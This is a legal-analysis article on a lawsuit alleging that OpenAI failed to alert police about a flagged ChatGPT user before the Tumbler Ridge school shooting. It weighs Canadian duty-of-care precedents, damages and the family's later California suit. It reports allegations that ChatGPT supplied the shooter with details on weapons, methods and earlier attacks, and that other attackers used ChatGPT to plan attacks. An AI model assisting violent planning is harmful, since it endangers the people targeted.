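Plaintiffs routinely and properly allege what they believe happened, then use the exchange of documents to find out whether they are right. The family's lawyers said it was suing "to learn the whole truth about how and why" the shooting happened, to obtain compensation, and to prevent another attack, according to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

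### The losses claimed

The family alleges that Maya has a catastrophic brain injury, permanent cognitive and physical disability, scarring, depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, and paralysis of the right side of her body (hemiplegia). One bullet entered her head above the left eye, and the left half of the brain controls the right side of the body.

Part of Maya's own claim is for non-pecuniary damages, which compensate for pain, suffering and loss of enjoyment of life. The rest is financial and covers lost earnings and reduced capacity to earn and do housework. A 12-year-old has hardly any past earnings to lose, and lawyers tend to include that item as a matter of form. The loss of future earning capacity could be very large because it covers a whole working life. A court would have to estimate it from statistics and from what it could infer about the career she might have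 had.

Dahlia was not physically hurt, but the family claims she has post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety, depression and disturbed sleep. Tumbler RidgeLines reports that she witnessed the shooting, while Thiele mentions only that she was in lockdown. The difference could affect her claim because courts consider how close a person was to a traumatic event or its immediate aftermath before awarding damages for psychological injury. This may be why the lawyers also describe her later seeing her sister "intubated and sedated in hospital with significant swelling and visible physical injuries".

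Edmonds claims for the same psychological injuries, and for lost earnings and a diminished quality of life, according to IBTimes UK. Tumbler RidgeLines writes that she too "witnessed the tragedy", but nothing else in the published accounts of the claim places her inside the school. Her case would probably depend more on what she saw at the hospital and the months she spent caring for Maya.

The claim also covers the cost of Maya's public health care. Under British Columbia's Health Care Costs Recovery Act, an injured resident who sues the person responsible must also claim what the province has spent on treatment and is likely to spend in future. The government receives that money and must approve any settlement of this part of a case. A long hospital stay makes the sum substantial, even though the family pays little or nothing for the care. The province therefore had a financial interest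 in the family's lawsuit months before it announced its own.

The family may also have asked for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Two brief news digests, Particle.news' *Family of 12-Year-Old Tumbler Ridge Survivor Sues OpenAI* and AllMind's *Family of 12-year-old injured in Tumbler Ridge mass shooting sues OpenAI*, report that it did, but the fuller accounts do not mention it. Such a request would be unsurprising, because Canadian courts reserve punitive damages for conduct that departs markedly from ordinary standards of decency. Leaders who knowingly overruled a warning about a killer might meet that test, though an honest misjudgement would not.

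The claim does not name a sum, which is normal under the court's rules on general damages.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI did not immediately answer requests for comment from the Canadian Press or the Associated Press. It then gave the BBC a statement, relayed by IBTimes UK, in which a spokesperson called the shooting an "unspeakable event" and promised that the company would keep working with governments and police on changes. In the parts IBTimes UK quoted, OpenAI neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

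There is no public sign that OpenAI filed a formal response to the claim, and it may never have had to. Tech Newsday reported that OpenAI had 35 days to respond, but that period would have begun only when the company was served, so the earliest possible deadline was 13 April. The family's lawyers were withdrawing the claim by 29 April, when *Seven Tumbler Ridge families file lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (Knight, 2026) reported the new suits in California.

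## Whether Canadian law required OpenAI to warn police

No Canadian statute required OpenAI to report the first account in June 2025, and no Canadian court had held that a chatbot company owes anyone a duty to warn. The family was asking a judge to recognise a new duty of care. No judge in British Columbia ruled on whether that duty exists, because the family's lawyers were withdrawing the claim there by late April. The question could still arise in any court that applies the province's law.

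### How courts recognise a new duty

The test for a duty of care comes from *Cooper v. Hobart*, a British Columbia case that the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2001. An investor who had lost money through a mortgage broker sued the provincial registrar who licensed it, alleging that the registrar knew of serious problems and should have suspended the broker sooner or warned investors. The court found no duty of care because the registrar's duties were to the public as a whole, not to individual investors. Courts protect people's money less readily than their physical safety, so the case is not a close match, but it does show that a Canadian defendant who knew of a danger and gave no warning can avoid liability.

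A court first checks whether earlier cases have already settled whether a duty of care exists. Motorists owe one to other road users, for example, and manufacturers owe one to consumers. If no earlier case applies, the plaintiff must show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable and that the plaintiff and defendant had a close enough relationship (proximity). To assess proximity, judges look at what each side expected of the other, what they told each other and whether one relied on the other. Proving both foreseeability and proximity establishes a provisional duty of care. The defendant can then try to defeat it on policy grounds, by arguing that such a duty might cause wider harm.

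The family's best chance of avoiding the full test is to argue that ChatGPT is a product, since a manufacturer's duty of care is well established. That duty might cover the allegations about how OpenAI designed the chatbot, but it would not obviously extend to calling the police, which is a different precaution from making a safer product.

### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm

The leading recent decision on foreseeability is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Rankin (Rankin's Garage & Sales) v. J.J.* (2018). In July 2006, two teenagers who had been drinking found an unlocked car with its keys inside behind a garage in Paisley, Ontario. The 16-year-old, who had never driven on a road before, crashed it on the highway, and his 15-year-old passenger suffered a catastrophic brain injury. A jury put 37 percent of the blame on the garage, but the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the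 garage had owed the passenger no duty of care.

The evidence showed that the garage should have expected thieves, but not that it should have expected a thief to drive dangerously and hurt someone. The majority held that harm is not reasonably foreseeable just because it is possible, and that judges must ask, without "20/20 hindsight", what a sensible person would have foreseen.

This could help OpenAI's defence. Many people describe shootings to a chatbot and never hurt anyone, so violent writing may be no more certain to lead to real violence than a car theft is to lead to a crash. The warning about hindsight also helps OpenAI.

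But the evidence in the garage case concerned only theft, whereas OpenAI's staff were reading about gun violence, the kind of harm that Maya suffered. If some of them urged their leaders to call the police, the family would also have evidence that the defendant's own employees foresaw the danger, which plaintiffs rarely get. The legal test is objective, so the employees' opinion would not settle the matter, but it would be good evidence of what a reasonable company would have foreseen.

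Under Supreme Court of Canada precedent, the family would have to show that this type of harm to the class of people who suffered it was foreseeable. They would not have to show that OpenAI could have predicted this particular attack or exactly how it happened. Pupils would be an easy class to identify if the shooter wrote about schools, but if she wrote only about violence in general, OpenAI could argue that the class was everyone. Foreseeability is probably the easier half of the test for the family, but much depends on what the conversations contain.

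### Why the family insists on misfeasance

Proximity is harder. Maya had no dealings with OpenAI that anyone has described, and Canadian law does not generally oblige people to protect strangers.

In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada explained when the law requires people to protect others from harm by a third party. A couple in Ottawa held a bring-your-own-alcohol New Year's Eve party. One guest, whom the hosts knew to be a heavy drinker, had about 12 beers in two and a half hours, drove away and hit another car. The crash killed one of that car's passengers and paralysed another, a teenager named Zoe Childs, from the waist down. She sued the hosts, and the court unanimously ruled against her.

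The court distinguished between acts and failures to act. When a defendant's own act directly causes physical harm, foreseeability alone is usually enough to create a duty. When the defendant is accused of failing to act, the plaintiff must also prove a special link with the defendant. It is not enough that someone "has become a danger to others" and that the defendant could have stepped in.

This is why the family's lawyers used the word "misfeasance" in the claim. They might need to show little more than that the harm was foreseeable if ChatGPT helped to create the danger, but if OpenAI merely failed to report a dangerous person, they have to show a connection between the San Francisco company and a 12-year-old in Tumbler Ridge.

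Describing OpenAI's conduct as an act rather than a failure to act will not decide the matter, however. Childs's lawyers also argued that the hosts had acted, by organising a party where people drank. The court answered that the real complaint was that they had let a guest drink and then drive. OpenAI can argue that the real complaint here is that it let a user go without calling the police.

The Supreme Court of Canada left open the possibility that a host who keeps serving a visibly drunk guest, knowing that the guest will drive home, is helping to create the risk. The Ottawa hosts had served only three-quarters of a bottle of champagne, in small glasses at midnight. The family alleges that ChatGPT contributed much more, by telling the shooter about weapons, methods and earlier attacks. OpenAI will look more like a host who keeps serving if the records show that ChatGPT gave useful answers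 to someone whose messages the system had already flagged, and more like the Ottawa hosts if they show that she typed out violent scenarios and ChatGPT refused or deflected.

Even if the family proved misfeasance, OpenAI might not have had a duty to call the police. A judge could find that OpenAI had to design ChatGPT carefully but did not have to report users. The family responds that someone who creates a risk cannot then do nothing about it. The court accepted a version of this argument in *Childs*, saying that defendants who invite people into a risky situation remain responsible if they later fail to act.

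### When doing nothing can be negligent

In *Childs*, the court described three kinds of relationship that can create a duty to act, and treated them as guides rather than strict categories.

| Relationship | Examples the court gave | How the family could use it | What OpenAI could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defendant attracts people to an obvious risk that it created or controls | A boat captain whose passenger falls overboard; the organiser of a dangerous inner-tube race | OpenAI built ChatGPT and invited the public to use it | It invited the shooter, not Maya, and most uses of a chatbot are harmless |
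| The defendant supervises or controls a vulnerable person | Parents and children; teachers and students | The shooter was 17 and allegedly depended on ChatGPT for counselling | It could close an account but had no control over her life |
| The defendant performs a public function, or runs a business with implied responsibilities to the public | Police; bars | OpenAI profits from the public, monitors users for violence and had a procedure for police referrals | No law gave it a public role, and nobody in Tumbler Ridge relied on it |

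The shooter's age is of limited help to the family, because the Supreme Court of Canada held in the garage case that duties towards minors come from care, supervision and control, and not from age alone. The minor in that case was the injured plaintiff, whereas here the minor was the future attacker, so the family would have to show that OpenAI had enough control over her to be responsible for what she did to others. She was also an adult by the day of the attack.

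Bars are a better comparison. A bar can owe a duty to a stranger whom its drunk customer later hits while driving. The court gave several reasons in *Childs* for treating bars differently from private hosts. A bar can easily watch how much people drink. It works under strict licensing rules, which shape what the public expects of it. It also has a financial reason to serve too much, while other people suffer the harm.

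Like a bar, OpenAI could monitor the people it served, because it had scanning software and human reviewers. The family also alleges that it had a profit motive. In the garage case, the majority rejected the comparison with bars partly because a garage has no commercial relationship with car thieves. OpenAI had a commercial relationship with the shooter, at least in the sense that she used its service.

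The comparison with bars is weakest on regulation, because Canada had no licensing system for chatbots and no training requirement for the people who monitored them. A bar's customers also become dangerous because of what the bar sells, and the family would have to prove that ChatGPT similarly made the shooter dangerous. In the garage case, the court distinguished loaded guns, which are dangerous in themselves, from cars, which are everywhere and dangerous only in some hands. That distinction is awkward for the family because ChatGPT seems closer to a car.

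In *Fullowka v. Pinkerton's of Canada* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a security firm had owed a duty of care to the victims of someone else's deliberate killing. A striking worker had planted a bomb in the Giant Mine at Yellowknife in 1992, killing nine miners, and their families sued Pinkerton's, which guarded the mine. The court ruled for the firm because it had taken reasonable care. The case shows that a murderer's free choice does not automatically protect others from liability. But Pinkerton's had been hired to guard the mine, and the miners had every reason to count on it, whereas nobody had hired OpenAI to guard a school.

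Judges in British Columbia have applied *Childs* strictly. BC Injury Law quotes a decision on two men whom a heli-skiing company had paired as "buddies". One died, and his widow sued the other. The judge agreed that paired skiers should look out for each other as far as they can, but held that none of the relationships in *Childs* made this moral obligation a legal one. If skiing partners have no legal duty to act for each other, a court will want a good reason to impose one on a company to protect a stranger.

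### Permission to speak and an obligation to speak

The family's lawyers had a reason for making the "pseudo-therapist" allegation, and their wording of the duty they wanted closely follows *Smith v. Jones*. Renke's 1999 law review article, *Secrets and Lives: The Public Safety Exception to Solicitor-Client Privilege*, describes that case in detail.

The case involved a man facing trial in Vancouver for attacking a prostitute. His lawyer sent him to a psychiatrist, whom the courts called Dr. Smith, on the understanding that whatever the man said would stay confidential. The man told Dr. Smith that the attack had been a trial run, that he had planned to kill the woman and had prepared his basement for it, and that he intended to kill others. When Dr. Smith learned that the sentencing judge would not be told any of this, he asked a court for permission to disclose it.

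The Supreme Court allowed disclosure and set out three questions for deciding when public safety outweighs confidentiality. The table compares these questions with the family's wording.

| *Smith v. Jones* (1999) | The B.C. claim |
|---|---|
| Is there a clear risk to an identifiable person or group? | Risks to individuals "identified with reasonable specificity" |
| Is there a risk of serious bodily harm or death? | "Serious bodily harm or death" |
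| Is the danger imminent? | "Clear and imminent" |

The family's version is narrower in that it refers to individuals but not groups. The danger in *Smith v. Jones* was to prostitutes in one part of Vancouver, and nobody had to know their names. The pupils of a particular school would surely also count as an identifiable group. But the majority thought a threat against everyone in a city or community might be too vague, so a general wish to kill people would probably not qualify.

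The majority in *Smith v. Jones* read "imminent" more broadly than the word suggests, requiring a sense of urgency but setting no time limit. It gave the example of a prisoner who vows to kill someone on release three years later. This makes it easier to argue that "long-range planning" can pose an imminent risk. Eight months is well within three years, although the prisoner in the example has made a clear threat to kill someone at a definite time. OpenAI's own threshold also used the word "imminent", and a court might ask whether its reviewers read it too narrowly.

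*Smith v. Jones* was about whether Dr. Smith could speak, not whether he was liable for keeping silent. The trial judge went further and ordered him to disclose the danger, because the judge could think of no circumstances that would justify a psychiatrist in withholding it. The Court of Appeal changed the order to a permission, holding that the judge had no power to impose a duty in that kind of proceeding. The Supreme Court upheld the permission but never clearly said whether disclosure could be mandatory, which Renke calls one of the decision's most remarkable weaknesses.

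People who work with the rule often describe it as an obligation anyway, though Renke's account is closer to what the court ordered. *The Case That Has Psychiatrists Running Scared* (2009), an article in a psychiatry journal, says *Smith v. Jones* held that a doctor is "obliged" to warn or protect the potential victim. The law firm Neinstein (2025) also says Canadian psychiatrists have a duty to warn of imminent harm, but adds that no general statute requires this.

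Someone who is allowed to break confidence cannot use confidentiality as an excuse for silence, but they do not necessarily have to pay damages if they stay silent. Renke thought that professionals should have to disclose unless they had a good reason not to, but he treated whether victims could sue as a separate question. He also noted that the identity of the people at risk would matter more in a negligence case than in a confidentiality case. The family would therefore have to meet a stricter version of the requirement that Dr. Smith had satisfied.

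### The therapist cases

Canadian judges have considered the duty to warn in a few cases about actual therapists. They were influenced partly by a California rule that therapists must protect reasonably identifiable victims, which Lawfare discusses in its article on police and therapists. The Canadian rulings give the family's case only a little support.

In *Wenden v. Trikha*, an Alberta case from 1991, a seriously ill patient got out of a psychiatric hospital and drove at high speed, believing his car was a time machine. He ran a red light and badly injured a woman in another car. According to *The Case That Has Psychiatrists Running Scared*, the court accepted that the hospital might have been liable if anyone could have identified a victim in advance, but nobody could have, and the woman lost her case.

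A victim's family won in Ontario, in *Ahmed v. Stefaniu*. A psychiatrist changed a violent patient's status from involuntary to voluntary, and he left the hospital. About fifty days later, he killed his sister, with whom he lived. A jury found the psychiatrist negligent, and the court awarded the family $172,000. The Court of Appeal upheld the verdict in 2006, but noted that nobody had asked it to decide whether the psychiatrist owed the sister's family a duty of care, so the case is a weak precedent on that point. Her alleged mistake was also a medical decision about a patient in her hospital, rather than a failure to warn.

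*Ahmed* also shows how a trial can go for a defendant who misjudged a killer. When the dead woman's daughters testified, three jurors were in tears within a minute. The journal article cites research in which people who knew how a story ended could not disregard the ending, even when warned to. A jury that had seen Maya would have the same difficulty judging what OpenAI's staff should have thought in June 2025.

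The most recent decision is *McKee v. Shahid* (2025). A 27-year-old man with a history of addiction and mental illness stabbed his father to death in the family home, and his mother sued two of his psychiatrists. Canadian Lawyer's *Psychiatrists not liable for harm to third parties by patients* reports that a judge first threw out her claim but let her try again on part of it. Carolino's *Ontario Court of Appeal revives negligent treatment claim against psychiatrists* (2025) reports that the appeal court restored the allegation of negligent treatment. The court reasoned that the psychiatrists were not strangers to the parents, who belonged to a small group the doctors knew to be at risk.

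The mother separately alleged that the doctors had failed to warn her. The court left that allegation struck out because it contained too few facts, but gave permission to redraft it. The B.C. claim might have had the same problem, since the published extracts don't name anyone the shooter threatened.

In these cases, the plaintiffs who had some success were relatives whom the psychiatrist knew or could easily have thought of, while the stranger in the other car lost. By that reasoning, the shooter's mother and half-brother, who lived with her, were easier to foresee as victims than a pupil at her old school.

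*McKee* does give the family some help on procedure. The psychiatrists argued that liability would frighten doctors and patients and would conflict with a doctor's duty to the patient. The appeal court refused to decide either point without evidence. A judge in British Columbia would not have to follow an Ontario decision but might well find it persuasive. Since a claim is not bound to fail just because it is new, the judge could let one against OpenAI go ahead on the same basis.

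### Whether a chatbot can be a therapist

Unlike a psychiatrist, OpenAI could not examine a user in person, keep a medical file or have a dangerous person detained. ChatGPT cannot hold a licence, and OpenAI tells people in its terms of use not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice.

The family does not need to show that ChatGPT is a professional in the full sense. Courts sometimes impose duties on people who take on a role without the formal qualification for it, and a disclaimer to a user does not bind a stranger whom the user shoots. On their podcast about the case, the lawyers Tighe and Thiele ask whether AI platforms should meet the same standards as the human professionals they increasingly seek to replace. The argument has some force, because a company that gains users by offering them something like a counsellor to confide in has weak grounds to object when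 people expect it to accept some of a counsellor's responsibility.

Still, even a human psychiatrist's duty to warn strangers is unsettled in Canada, so a court could accept the comparison with psychiatrists and reject the family's claim. The comparison with bars would stretch the law less, because a business's duty to people injured by its customers already exists.

### What privacy law allowed

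Privacy law did not forbid a police referral. Section 7(3) of the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal privacy law for businesses, lists when an organisation may disclose personal information without the person's knowledge or consent. Two of the situations it lists could apply here.

- Paragraph (d) covers a report to a government body, such as the police, on the organisation's own initiative. The organisation needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a breach of the law that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit.
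- Paragraph (e) covers disclosure to a person who needs the information because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. If the individual concerned is alive, the organisation must tell that person in writing without delay.

British Columbia's own privacy act for businesses has a similar exception for compelling circumstances that affect anyone's health or safety.

These provisions weaken any suggestion that the law barred OpenAI from warning police, but they also offer the company some support. Both federal exceptions seem to require imminent danger, since one applies to an offence that is at least "about to be" committed and the other to an emergency. OpenAI could argue that its threshold was consistent with the statute. The family could reply that the company needed only reasonable grounds, not certainty. The notice requirement is a drawback in an emergency because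 it means alerting a possibly violent person to the report.

The section says "may" throughout. It protects a company that reports, and creates no liability for one that does not.

Canadian legislatures have chosen to impose reporting duties in some situations. Internet service providers must notify police when they have reasonable grounds to believe someone is using their service to commit a child sexual abuse material offence. Hospitals in British Columbia must report gunshot wounds. Quebec's charter of rights goes further and requires everyone to help a person whose life is in danger, but it does not apply in British Columbia. None of these laws required a company to report a chatbot user who described shooting people. A judge could conclude that creating such a duty should be left to elected politicians, and the trial judge in *Childs* gave a similar reason for ruling against the injured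 teenager.

### The objection that companies would report too much

At the policy stage of the test, OpenAI's best argument would be that this duty would push companies to report almost anyone who raised concern, because they could face enormous damages for missing one killer but very little liability for sending police to an innocent person's door. Law professor Michael Geist preferred that AI companies be more open rather than make more police reports.

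Renke wrote that trained psychiatrists struggle to predict violence more accurately than lay people, and that they risk wrongly labelling people as dangerous. OpenAI's reviewers had only text to judge from. If troubled users knew that their words might reach the police, some might stop confiding in anyone, or move to a chatbot that nobody monitors.

Three of the nine judges in *Smith v. Jones* had a similar fear about psychiatric patients. Renke called this speculation and cited a survey, discussed by an Ontario court, in which the lack of guaranteed confidentiality did not seem to deter people from seeking help. Chatbot users may behave differently, since they can switch to another service in seconds. OpenAI would need its own evidence, because the defendant has to prove the policy reasons against a duty.

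Lior (2026), a law professor at Drexel University in Philadelphia, proposes a narrower duty that would answer part of the objection. It would arise only after a system had flagged a user and people had reviewed the case, and it could begin with the most serious and credible threats. The first account would meet the procedural requirements, since software flagged it and staff read it. The duty would require no new surveillance because it would apply only to conversations a company had already chosen to read.

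However, a company could avoid this duty by employing fewer reviewers, or none. The family's wording would prevent this by covering what OpenAI "ought to have known" as well as what it knew. But a duty to find dangerous users requires companies to watch everyone more closely, so a court would have to choose which of the two effects to accept.

Negligence law already limits over-reporting to some extent. A duty of care requires only reasonable care, and Pinkerton's won its case even though it owed the miners a duty. A company that investigated properly and made a defensible decision not to call the police should also win. But it might face years of litigation first, which is probably enough to make a cautious legal department report more people.

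### What Ottawa and British Columbia have proposed

A statute could settle much of this by stating which threats companies must report, to whom and how quickly. Law360 Canada's *OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge tragedy* argues that the case has exposed significant gaps in the law and the hardest task will be balancing regulation and oversight against individual privacy.

In March, Eby pressed for a federal duty to report, and Ottawa has since tabled online-harms legislation that deals partly with chatbots. Lee, the B.C. lawyer, considers that legislation slow and broader than the problem. She has called the province's own lawsuit against OpenAI "a years-long bet on an untested duty of care". When the suit was announced, she argued that the province should also pass a reporting law, which she thinks it could do in a single session.

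She is right that a statute would be quicker and clearer than waiting for a judgment. She may be too optimistic in thinking that the province has complete control over such a law, because only Parliament can make criminal law and OpenAI could challenge a provincial rule on that ground. The drafters would also have to choose a threshold for warning police. If they copied the words "credible" and "imminent", a company could make the same decision OpenAI made in June 2025 and argue that it had obeyed the law.

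A reporting law would not automatically let victims sue, either. The Supreme Court decided in 1983, in a case about a shipment of infested grain, that breaking a statute is not in itself negligence, although a court can treat it as evidence of negligence. Legislators would have to add a right to compensation. Unless they made the law retroactive, it would not apply to what OpenAI did in 2025, so Maya's family would still need a judge to recognise a new duty of care.

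## April 2026: the family's second suit, in California

On 29 April 2026, 51 days after filing in Vancouver, the family sued again in the US federal court in San Francisco. Their lawyers filed six other suits over the shooting that day. The family's case is called *M.G. v. Altman* because US federal courts identify children by their initials.

### What became of the B.C. claim

The family almost certainly abandoned the B.C. claim, but no published source confirms that their lawyers formally ended it. Knight reported that the Vancouver law firm said on the day of the California filing that the earlier claim "is being withdrawn". Global News reported that legal action in Canada had started and was then "severed to pursue litigation stateside". Lawyers normally use "severed" for splitting one case into parts, so it is unclear from this wording whether the claim was withdrawn. On the day of the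 California filing, Sagan (2026) wrote in *Tumbler Ridge victims' families sue OpenAI* that the family "has also filed suit in B.C." and did not mention a withdrawal.

A plaintiff in British Columbia can discontinue a claim by filing a notice, and generally does not need the court's permission before the case is set for trial. Discontinuing does not stop the plaintiff from suing again over the same events. If the California court declines to hear the case, the family could therefore start over in Vancouver, as long as the deadline to sue has not passed. Edmonds probably has until early 2028, and her daughters have much longer.

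The caption of the California complaint does not include Dahlia. If the lawyers did withdraw the first claim, her own case was no longer before any court at the end of April, though she has years left to file a new one.

### The two law firms

Rice Parsons Leoni & Elliott, which had filed the B.C. claim, remained the families' Canadian counsel under John Rice. It brought in Edelson PC, a Chicago firm led by Jay Edelson, for the American suits. Rice and Edelson met families in Tumbler Ridge before filing.

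Edelson PC had been interested in the case for some time. By early April it had published a page on its website, *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, questioning whether OpenAI's policies accounted for the risk of not reporting a user as well as the risk of reporting too many. The firm had already sued OpenAI in August 2025 for the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That December it sued again for the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself. The firm alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's paranoid belief that his mother was a threat to him.

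This experience helps the Tumbler Ridge families because the earlier cases raise many of the same questions about how OpenAI designed and tested ChatGPT. The firm also has a commercial interest in making the cases sound strong. On a page advertising its AI work, Edelson PC (2026) describes the complaints as alleging that OpenAI "knew about the shooting eight months in advance". Further down the page, the firm summarises narrower allegations that staff thought a user posed a threat of gun violence, not that anyone knew of an attack planned for February.

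Edelson PC works for a share of the winnings, so its clients pay nothing if they lose. Suing in the United States also reduces the family's risk, because each side there generally pays its own lawyers, while in British Columbia the loser normally pays part of the winner's legal bill.

### How the two pleadings differ

Both cases are based on the same events, and the California complaint repeats much of the B.C. claim. The table lists the main differences.

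| | B.C. claim, 9 March | California complaint, 29 April |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs | Edmonds, Maya and Dahlia | Maya and Edmonds |
| Defendants | Five OpenAI companies | OpenAI and Sam Altman |
| Legal basis | Negligence, including careless design and failure to warn | Negligence, product liability, aiding and abetting, and unfair competition |
| What staff concluded | The posts showed an imminent risk of serious harm | The user posed a credible and specific threat of gun violence against real people |
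| OpenAI's motive | It put user engagement ahead of safety | It feared the precedent that a police report would set, and the effect on its value |
| The second account | OpenAI failed to detect and ban it | OpenAI told users how to return after it deactivated them |
| Earlier attacks | ChatGPT described them to the shooter | Other attackers had used ChatGPT, so OpenAI knew the danger |
| Remedy | Damages, with no sum stated | Damages set by a jury, with US$1 billion or more as the lawyers' likely request |

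The seven complaints as a group also include claims for wrongful death, which do not apply to Maya because she survived.

Naming Altman as a defendant makes the suit more serious for OpenAI, but the claims against him may be hard to prove. A chief executive is not automatically liable for a company's wrongdoing, so the plaintiffs have to show that he took part in it. Nobody has publicly produced evidence that he knew about the shooter's account in June 2025. The plaintiffs allege that "Sam Altman and his leadership team knew what silence meant" for the town, which leaves open who told him and when.

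Aiding and abetting is the most serious of the new legal claims. In California, a person who helps someone commit a wrong can share liability only if they actually knew about the wrong and gave substantial help. The US Supreme Court took a similar approach under a federal anti-terrorism law in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), ruling that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by failing to remove the group's supporters. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can answer that ChatGPT writes its own replies and that OpenAI's staff had read this user's messages, but they would still need to connect the help to the shooting.

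The unfair competition claim does not allow damages, but a court can use it to order a company to change how it does business. Edelson told the Canadian Press that the main goal was to get "a dangerous product off market", according to CFJC Today's *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In the complaint, the plaintiffs say OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from discussing violence and self-harm at all. A court might hesitate to order that, since it would also affect novelists, students and people looking for help.

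#### The new facts

According to Global News, the plaintiffs describe in their complaints three attacks from the months before OpenAI reviewed the shooter's account. In January 2025, a man asked ChatGPT about explosives and how to avoid surveillance before he blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. In April, a gunman at Florida State University asked ChatGPT how to fire a shotgun and when the student union would be busiest. In May, a boy in Finland stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school after preparing for nearly four months with ChatGPT's help.

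These cases could help the family on foreseeability. A company that knows some users have gone from chatting to killing has less reason to assume the next one is fantasising. But the plaintiffs must show what OpenAI knew by June 2025, and the dates of the attacks don't establish that. Its knowledge is easiest to show in the Las Vegas case, because police announced the man's use of ChatGPT within days.

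One weakness of the B.C. claim was that nobody had identified a person whom the shooter threatened. If OpenAI's investigators did conclude that she posed a specific threat to "real people", the family could argue that OpenAI knew who needed protection, or could have found out. But the lawyers had not seen the conversations when they made this allegation. Edelson told Global News what he expected to find "when we see the chats", predicting that ChatGPT had been "actively pushing the shooter into this mindset".

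On the shooter's second account, the plaintiffs say OpenAI misled the public when it said it had banned the shooter. They allege that OpenAI only "deactivates" accounts, that anyone can return within minutes by registering again, and that OpenAI gave users clear instructions for doing so. "Those instructions were no accident," they write, as quoted in CP24's *Tumbler Ridge families seek US$1 billion in OpenAI lawsuit* (2026). This is a stronger allegation than a failure to detect the account, because giving instructions is an act rather than an omission. It would be much weaker if OpenAI wrote the instructions for people who had closed their own accounts, or if the shooter never saw them.

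The allegation about motive has the least support. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI's leaders feared that one report to the RCMP would oblige them to report every similar user, which would require a dedicated team and reveal how many dangerous users ChatGPT had. The plaintiffs call this "a question of corporate survival" and point to a coming stock-market listing that could value OpenAI at about US$1 trillion. But the listing was close when they sued in April 2026, ten months after OpenAI made its decision about the account. To show that money influenced that decision, they would need messages from June 2025 or testimony about that time.

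The complaints compare OpenAI to Ford, which kept selling the Pinto in the 1970s after its engineers warned that the fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. The lawyers may also have chosen the comparison because they want a jury to award large punitive damages. In early 1978, a California jury awarded US$125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who had been 13 when a Pinto fire severely burned him. The trial judge cut the sum to US$3.5 million.

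### Canada's cap on pain and suffering

The lawyers openly gave financial reasons for leaving British Columbia. In a statement reported by Knight, they said that Canadian law capped damages for pain and suffering at about $470,000 and that Canada's largest punitive award was $1.5 million. (Sums in this section are in Canadian dollars unless marked US$.) They also objected to the province's rules on compensation for the families of children who die.

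The cap comes from *Andrews v. Grand & Toy*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in January 1978, a few weeks before the Pinto verdict. James Andrews was 21 when a traffic accident in Alberta paralysed his arms and legs. The court reasoned that no sum can make up for such an injury, so money for pain and suffering should go towards things that make life more bearable. It also reasoned that Andrews needed less of this money because he would receive full payment for his care. The judges worried that awards would climb as they had in the United States, and that the public would pay for them through insurance. They capped awards for pain and suffering at $100,000, except in unusual circumstances.

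On the same day, the court applied the limit to Diane Teno, whose case is closer to Maya's. Teno was four when a car hit her as she crossed the street from an ice-cream truck, leaving her with brain damage.

Courts raise the limit with inflation. Canada's consumer price index, which is set at 100 for the year 2002, stood at about 35.1 in January 1978 and about 165 in early 2026:

$100,000 × (165 ÷ 35.1) ≈ $470,000

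This matches the lawyers' figure. The cap has therefore kept pace with inflation, but not with incomes or the size of companies like OpenAI.

The cap applies only to non-pecuniary damages. It doesn't cover cost of care or lost earnings, which are financial losses that a court can calculate how much money it would take to replace. In *Andrews*, the Alberta appeal court had allowed the plaintiff $1,000 a month for care, on the basis that he could live in an institution. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's figure of $4,135 a month so that he could live at home. The capped part made up about 12 percent of his total award of $817,344.

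So although the lawyers are right about the cap, $470,000 is far from the most that Maya could have recovered in Canada.

### Psychological injury to relatives

The Canadian rules also affect Edmonds and Dahlia, neither of whom suffered a physical injury. In *Mustapha v. Culligan* (2008), a man became seriously depressed after seeing a dead fly in a bottle of water. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that his illness was real but ruled against him, because a person of ordinary resilience would not foreseeably have reacted that way. But OpenAI would struggle to argue that a child or her mother was unusually fragile for being traumatised by a shooting.

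*Saadati v. Moorhead* (2017), a British Columbia case, established that a plaintiff does not need a psychiatric diagnosis to recover damages for mental injury. A truck driver's personality changed after a crash, and the Supreme Court of Canada restored his $100,000 award based on testimony from his friends and family.

The British Columbia Court of Appeal has been strict with people who sue over an injury to somebody else, which neither man did. In *Rhodes v. Canadian National Railway* (1990), a woman whose son had died in a train crash in Alberta lost because she was far away when it happened and never saw the immediate aftermath. In *Devji v. Burnaby* (1999), a family who viewed a daughter's body in hospital after a car accident also lost. Dahlia, who was at the school, has a much better claim under these decisions than her mother. Edmonds could argue that her case is different because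 she saw Maya alive and in critical condition, but that would be a hard argument to make.

California law is no more generous on this point. Under *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), a relative can generally recover for the distress of seeing someone injured only if they were present and understood what was happening. The plaintiff, a mother who found her son unconscious in the road, lost because she had not seen or heard the car hit him. That decision would make it hard for Edmonds to recover damages in California for her own trauma, so most of the financial advantage of suing there belongs to Maya.

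### Punitive damages and juries

Canadian courts award punitive damages only when compensation is not enough to punish and deter the defendant, and the sum must be no larger than that purpose requires. The best-known award, in *Whiten v. Pilot Insurance* (2002), was $1 million against an insurer that had accused a family of burning down their own house and refused to pay their claim. The $1.5 million record is probably an Ontario jury's award against another insurer, which the province's Court of Appeal upheld in 2023.

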